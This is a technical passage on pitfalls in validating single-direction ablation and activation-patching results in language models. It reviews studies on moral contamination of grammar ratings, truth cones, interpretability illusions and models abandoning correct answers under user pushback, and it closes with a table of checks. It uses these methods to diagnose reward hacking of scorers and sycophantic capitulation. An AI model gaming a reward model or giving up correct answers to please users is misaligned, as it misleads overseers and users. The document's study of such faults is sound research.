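*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) studied a fault that closely resembles a hacked score. The study used 17 actions, from very immoral to very virtuous, each described in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and of morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the language model Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings of the same sentences had a correlation of 0.45 with people's moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score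 of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

They computed a morality direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones, then tried to ablate it. Ordinary ablation "did not produce reliable validation findings", so they doubled the removal strength to α = 2, which reverses the component's sign, and applied the edit to one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68 and brought its grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between the model's ratings of how expensive objects were and their actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, did not change consistently.

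Cho and colleagues describe this as repairing the confusion by selective ablation, but the doubled strength makes that reading doubtful. Suppose the grammar rating equals g + m, where g is true grammatical quality and m is the moral contamination, uncorrelated with g and equally variable. If all the contamination runs along v, then α = 1 leaves g, a perfect rating, while α = 2 leaves g − m, which agrees with true quality no better than the original rating did. An improvement at α = 2 fits better with half of the contamination running along v and half elsewhere. Ordinary ablation (α = 1) then leaves g + 0.5m, while α = 2 leaves g, because it reverses the sign of the half along v, which then cancels the other half.

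This is one possible explanation, because the real network is not linear and Cho and colleagues reported only that ordinary ablation was unreliable. But an edit can correct a score by adding an error that offsets the excess, and this does not show that the excess depended on v.

For a linear scorer, closing the gap at a tuned strength proves little, because any direction that overlaps with both w and d can close it at some strength, positive or negative. An edit of strength α lowers the gap by α(w·v)(v·d), so a direction that closes 40 per cent of the gap at α = 1 closes all of it at α = 2.5, and a random direction that closes 0.1 per cent at α = 1 closes all of it at α = 1,000. The gap closed at α = 1 is the informative figure, and a study that uses another strength should report both.

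Cho and colleagues chose the strength by checking whether the edit disrupted the property it targeted, and their main findings concern other ratings. That is better than choosing the strength that gives the best headline result. However, they also varied the layer, and the rise from 0.20 to 0.55 comes from the most favourable one. Testing a placebo direction with the same choice of strengths and layers would show how much improvement the search alone can produce.

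### Several directions that each close the gap

Even when removing one direction closes the whole gap, removing a different direction may close it too. For example, if the head is w = (1, 1, 1) and hacked answers differ from clean ones by d = (10, 10, −10), the gap is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. Removing the first coordinate closes the gap, and so does removing the second, which is at right angles to the first. Removing both leaves the hacked answers 10 points behind. Two researchers who each tried only one of these coordinates could both truthfully report a direction that accounts for 100 per cent of the exploit.

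Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for this in language models that answered "Yes" or "No" to statements about simple facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Earlier work had found a single truth direction in such models. Yu and colleagues searched instead for a concept cone, the set of all mixtures of several perpendicular directions in which no direction has a negative weight. They trained the directions so that adding one would make the model say "Yes" to false statements, ablating one would make it say "No" to true statements, and neither edit would change its answers to unrelated requests much. They then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often ablating one turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

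| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, almost any mixture of up to five directions worked nearly as well as a single one. Similarly, a 2024 study found one direction for refusal, and later studies found several.

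Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the ordinary difference-of-means direction. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the first direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others had cosines of a few billionths. The researchers take this as evidence that the difference of means captures only one aspect of truth. The cosines of 0.12 to 0.23 support that, but the tiny ones probably reflect the procedure. Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values near a billionth arise only when some step forces the directions to be at right angles.

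The search also selected directions for their ability to flip an answer, so the results show that several directions can do this, but not that the model normally uses them all to represent truth. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews. For toxic language they could not find even a single valid direction, and ablating one of their two candidates made the output unintelligible.

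A direct check for a hacked score is to fit a second direction on the same examples, at right angles to the first, and remove the two separately and together. If each removal alone closes most of the gap and removing both overshoots it, as in the example, the score does not depend on just one direction.

### Refitting on separate halves of the data

If the examples determine the direction poorly, different examples would give a different direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested for this in Llama-3.3-70B, which responded to 42 out of 100 mildly awkward requests by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The study split the requests into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two difference-of-means directions had the cosine of 0.82 mentioned earlier, while the two directions from a ridge fit (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) had a cosine of only 0.29.

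The ridge directions predicted about as well as the difference of means. On requests outside the half used for fitting, they ranked the two kinds of response with scores of 0.96 and 0.91, against 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means, where 0.5 is guessing. With 50 examples and 8,192 numbers in each internal state, many weight vectors separate the examples, and a small change in the data can lead the fit to a different one. Good prediction on new inputs therefore doesn't show that the researcher has identified a particular direction.

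We can estimate how close each direction was to the one that unlimited data of the same kind would give. If each half gives that direction plus independent noise, the cosine between the halves is roughly the square of each half's cosine with the unlimited-data direction. This puts each half's cosine with the unlimited-data direction at about 0.91 for the difference of means and 0.54 for the ridge fit.

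A stable direction can still represent the wrong thing, because any confound in the data appears in both halves. The requests that led to clarifying questions were also more ambiguous. A classifier trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own internal states predicted which requests would lead to a question with 87 per cent accuracy. One trained on the states of a much smaller model, which had written none of the responses, reached 72 per cent. Much of the predictable difference therefore came from the requests themselves, and a direction for ambiguity would have been just as stable across the halves.

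### Switching on a pathway the model does not use

Optimising a direction for its effect risks what Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They study substitution, also known as activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input, records the coordinate along v, then runs the model on a second input and replaces its coordinate with the recorded one. If the output changes to match the first input, the researcher may wrongly conclude that v carries the relevant information.

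They show how this can fail in a network that copies a number. For an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first hidden number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Substituting the coordinate from the input 5 into the run on the input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, even though v gives no weight to the third number, which determines the output in unedited runs. The first hidden number differs between the inputs, so the coordinate along v differs too, and substituting it changes the second number, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first part of the direction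 disconnected and the second part dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary". They trained a direction to represent which name came first, inside a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. Substituting along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. The layer turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Substituting the layer's entire hidden state slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights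 with random numbers, so a substitution could succeed without anything the layer had learned.

By contrast, a direction in the residual stream just after this layer reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, reversing it on average. Without the part of the direction that the main later components could not read, the reduction was 127.5 per cent. Substituting the whole state reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent.

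### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the training method that had produced the GPT-2 directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. In their view, real inputs vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so any faithful direction will usually have a part with no effect, and finding such a part is not evidence of a mistake.

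They apply the check to the copying network's third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the right answer. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of that direction can affect the output. Substituting along this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the full effect, so the right answer fails the check.

This counterexample depends on the length of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is less than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define substitution for directions of length 1. Rescaling it makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues suggest. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the right answer passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its effective part, once rescaled, is the same vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice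 as much as the right answer. In the copying network the check therefore does not separate good directions from bad ones, with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is weak there, though for a different reason.

They also argue that the GPT-2 experiment found no effect large enough to need explaining away. The 46.7 per cent reduction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas their own work routinely finds directions that succeed far more often, about 85 per cent of the time in one example. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if the prediction rarely changes. The objection is also weaker against the same paper's experiments on facts, where directions that depended on a disconnected part did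 make a model give a different answer.

The two sides may not be far apart. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both sides accept that a successful substitution can depend on a part of the direction that normally has no effect, but they differ on whether to call that a false finding. The first paper concedes that the distinction between misleading and faithful directions is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one. The distinction is more meaningful in a real model, whose layers are separate components that a researcher can test one by one.

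### How far the problem applies to removal

Makelov and colleagues note that the same reasoning covers the edit h − (v·h)v, and it holds in the copying network. For the input 5, ablating (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is −5 + 5 = 0. For the input 1, the output is also 0. If 5 were a hacked score and 1 a clean one, the ablation would remove the whole difference between them, because it writes a negative value into the dormant number that cancels the signal in the unchanged third number. Removal is therefore as vulnerable as substitution when the researcher trains a direction to have an effect.

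Using the difference of means gives some protection against writing into a dormant coordinate, because that coordinate has the same average in both groups and so contributes only sampling noise to the difference. In the copying network, the two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and ablating that direction leaves (0, 0, 0) without changing the dormant coordinate. A classifier's weights lack this protection. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, the best classifier gave weight to a coordinate that padding did not change.

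Parts of a direction that do not affect the output can still make the test misleading. The difference (4, 0, 4) gives the first hidden number as much weight as the third, although the output does not depend on the first. In the worked example with d = (1, 0, 2), a coordinate that did not affect the output let a held-out exploit keep 80 per cent of its advantage. The researcher should therefore test inputs in which features that usually occur together appear separately.

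The position of the edit also matters. A reward head computes the score from the final embedding alone, so no part of the score can bypass the embedding, and the embedding cannot be an unimportant component as the GPT-2 layer was. However, the check that removes the ineffective part of v is useful only for edits inside the network. At the final embedding, only one direction, w, affects the score because the head outputs a single number, so the effective part of every direction is w itself after rescaling.

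### Five measurement hazards

Measurement faults can also produce or hide an effect. Aamir and Bin Adil studied chat models that abandon correct answers when a user objects, and documented five choices that changed their results.

1. Numerical precision. Lower precision changed about one label in ten, as mentioned earlier. The largest ablation effect was 4.8 percentage points, so a difference in precision between the edited and unedited runs could have swamped it.

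2. Mixing two outcomes. A model can give up a correct answer by switching to a wrong one or by committing to no answer. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, plain objections did more harm than emotional ones when they counted only switches to a wrong answer (an odds ratio of 0.41). When they counted both outcomes, emotional objections appeared to do more harm (1.47), though this reversed result was not statistically significant.

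3. Wording. The original objections led a model to commit to no answer in 0.9 per cent of cases, but three of the four new wordings did so in 25 to 30 per cent. The new wordings lacked an explicit request to reconsider, and models often responded to the framing instead. Told that its friends disagreed, for example, a model might reply that it had no friends. Between 50 and 99 per cent of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were replies of this sort.

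4. The editing software. Ablation requires a program that can change a model's internal states while it runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, this program produced repetitive loops in 13 per cent of cases, against less than 1 per cent for an ordinary program with the same weights. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation, so they did not bias the comparison, but the model under test was not behaving normally.

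5. The threshold for significance. For each attention head, Aamir and Bin Adil first set the threshold at the mean of the shuffled-label results plus two standard deviations. Some heads had such extreme shuffled results that no real head could pass. The best head in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.840 and failed its own threshold of 0.924, although it beat the stricter-sounding threshold of 0.821 based on the maximum over all heads.

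Most of these problems apply directly to scorers. A reward model can give slightly different scores at different numerical precisions. If a hacked answer no longer wins after the direction is removed, it may have lost its undeserved points, or it may now be tied with all the other answers.

### Ablating a direction that failed validation

Before ablating any directions, Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether each could separate abandoned from defended answers on questions not used to fit it. A direction passed if it scored at least 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. They ablated two directions that passed and one that failed.

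| Model | Validation score | Rate of abandoning correct answers before ablation | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

They conclude that the validation score, not statistical significance, predicts whether a direction matters causally. The failed direction had scored above its shuffled-label threshold, so a study that tested only for significance would have reported it as a discovery.

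The failed direction's interval overlaps with that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points. If they are treated as independent, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 8.0 points in favour of the passing direction to 2.7 against it. The contrast with Llama is firmer, at 6.2 points with an interval from about 1.3 to 11.1. But Llama's direction had passed validation, so a direction can pass and still have no effect.

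Each direction also came from a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the direction's quality from the effects of other differences between the models. Ablating a good direction and a poor one in the same model would isolate the effect of quality. A fourth model, with 14 billion parameters, passed with a score of 0.720. Ablating its direction would have tested the pattern, but the researchers postponed this to stay within their budget.

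The direction that worked also has a rival explanation, which is that it detects the wording of the objection. Each question received each kind of objection only once, so every matched comparison between an abandoned and a defended answer also compared two kinds of objection. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57 per cent of the heads in the first layer exceeded their individual thresholds. Those heads were probably detecting wording, because a first layer has done too little processing to represent a decision about whether to give in. To test this explanation, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction within each kind of objection. These directions all had positive cosines with one another and with the main direction, so the main direction probably captures more than wording, though it may still partly reflect it.

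### Pitfalls and checks

The table lists the ways in which a single-direction result can mislead, with a check for each.

| Pitfall | Check that detects it |
|---|---|
| The fitted gap closes whatever the scorer does | Test on kinds of input that played no part in the fitting |
| The removal destroys unrelated information | Remove the same number of random dimensions, measure ordinary accuracy, and restore the property to see whether the score recovers |
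| Zero lies far outside the normal range along v | Repeat with the clean average as the target, and report the distance from zero in standard deviations |
| The researcher raised the strength until an effect appeared | Report the result at α = 1 and the whole curve, and tune a placebo direction over the same range |
| Other directions close the gap equally well | Fit a second direction at right angles to the first, then remove each alone and both together |
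| The direction depends on the particular examples | Fit it on separate halves of the data and report the cosine |
| The direction is stable but represents a confound | Match the inputs, and test whether a model without the behaviour separates them too |
| The edit switches on a normally unused pathway | Use the difference of means instead of a direction trained for its effect. Inside the network, also substitute the whole component |
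| Any fitted contrast would have worked | Fit a placebo direction by the same procedure and give it the same edit |
| Precision or software changes the outcome | Run the edited and unedited conditions with the same program and precision, and compare the unedited one with an ordinary run |
| One measure combines different outcomes | Count each outcome separately, and read a sample of the outputs |
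| A control shows "no effect" because it has too few examples | Report the interval for the difference between the real edit and the control, in the same model |
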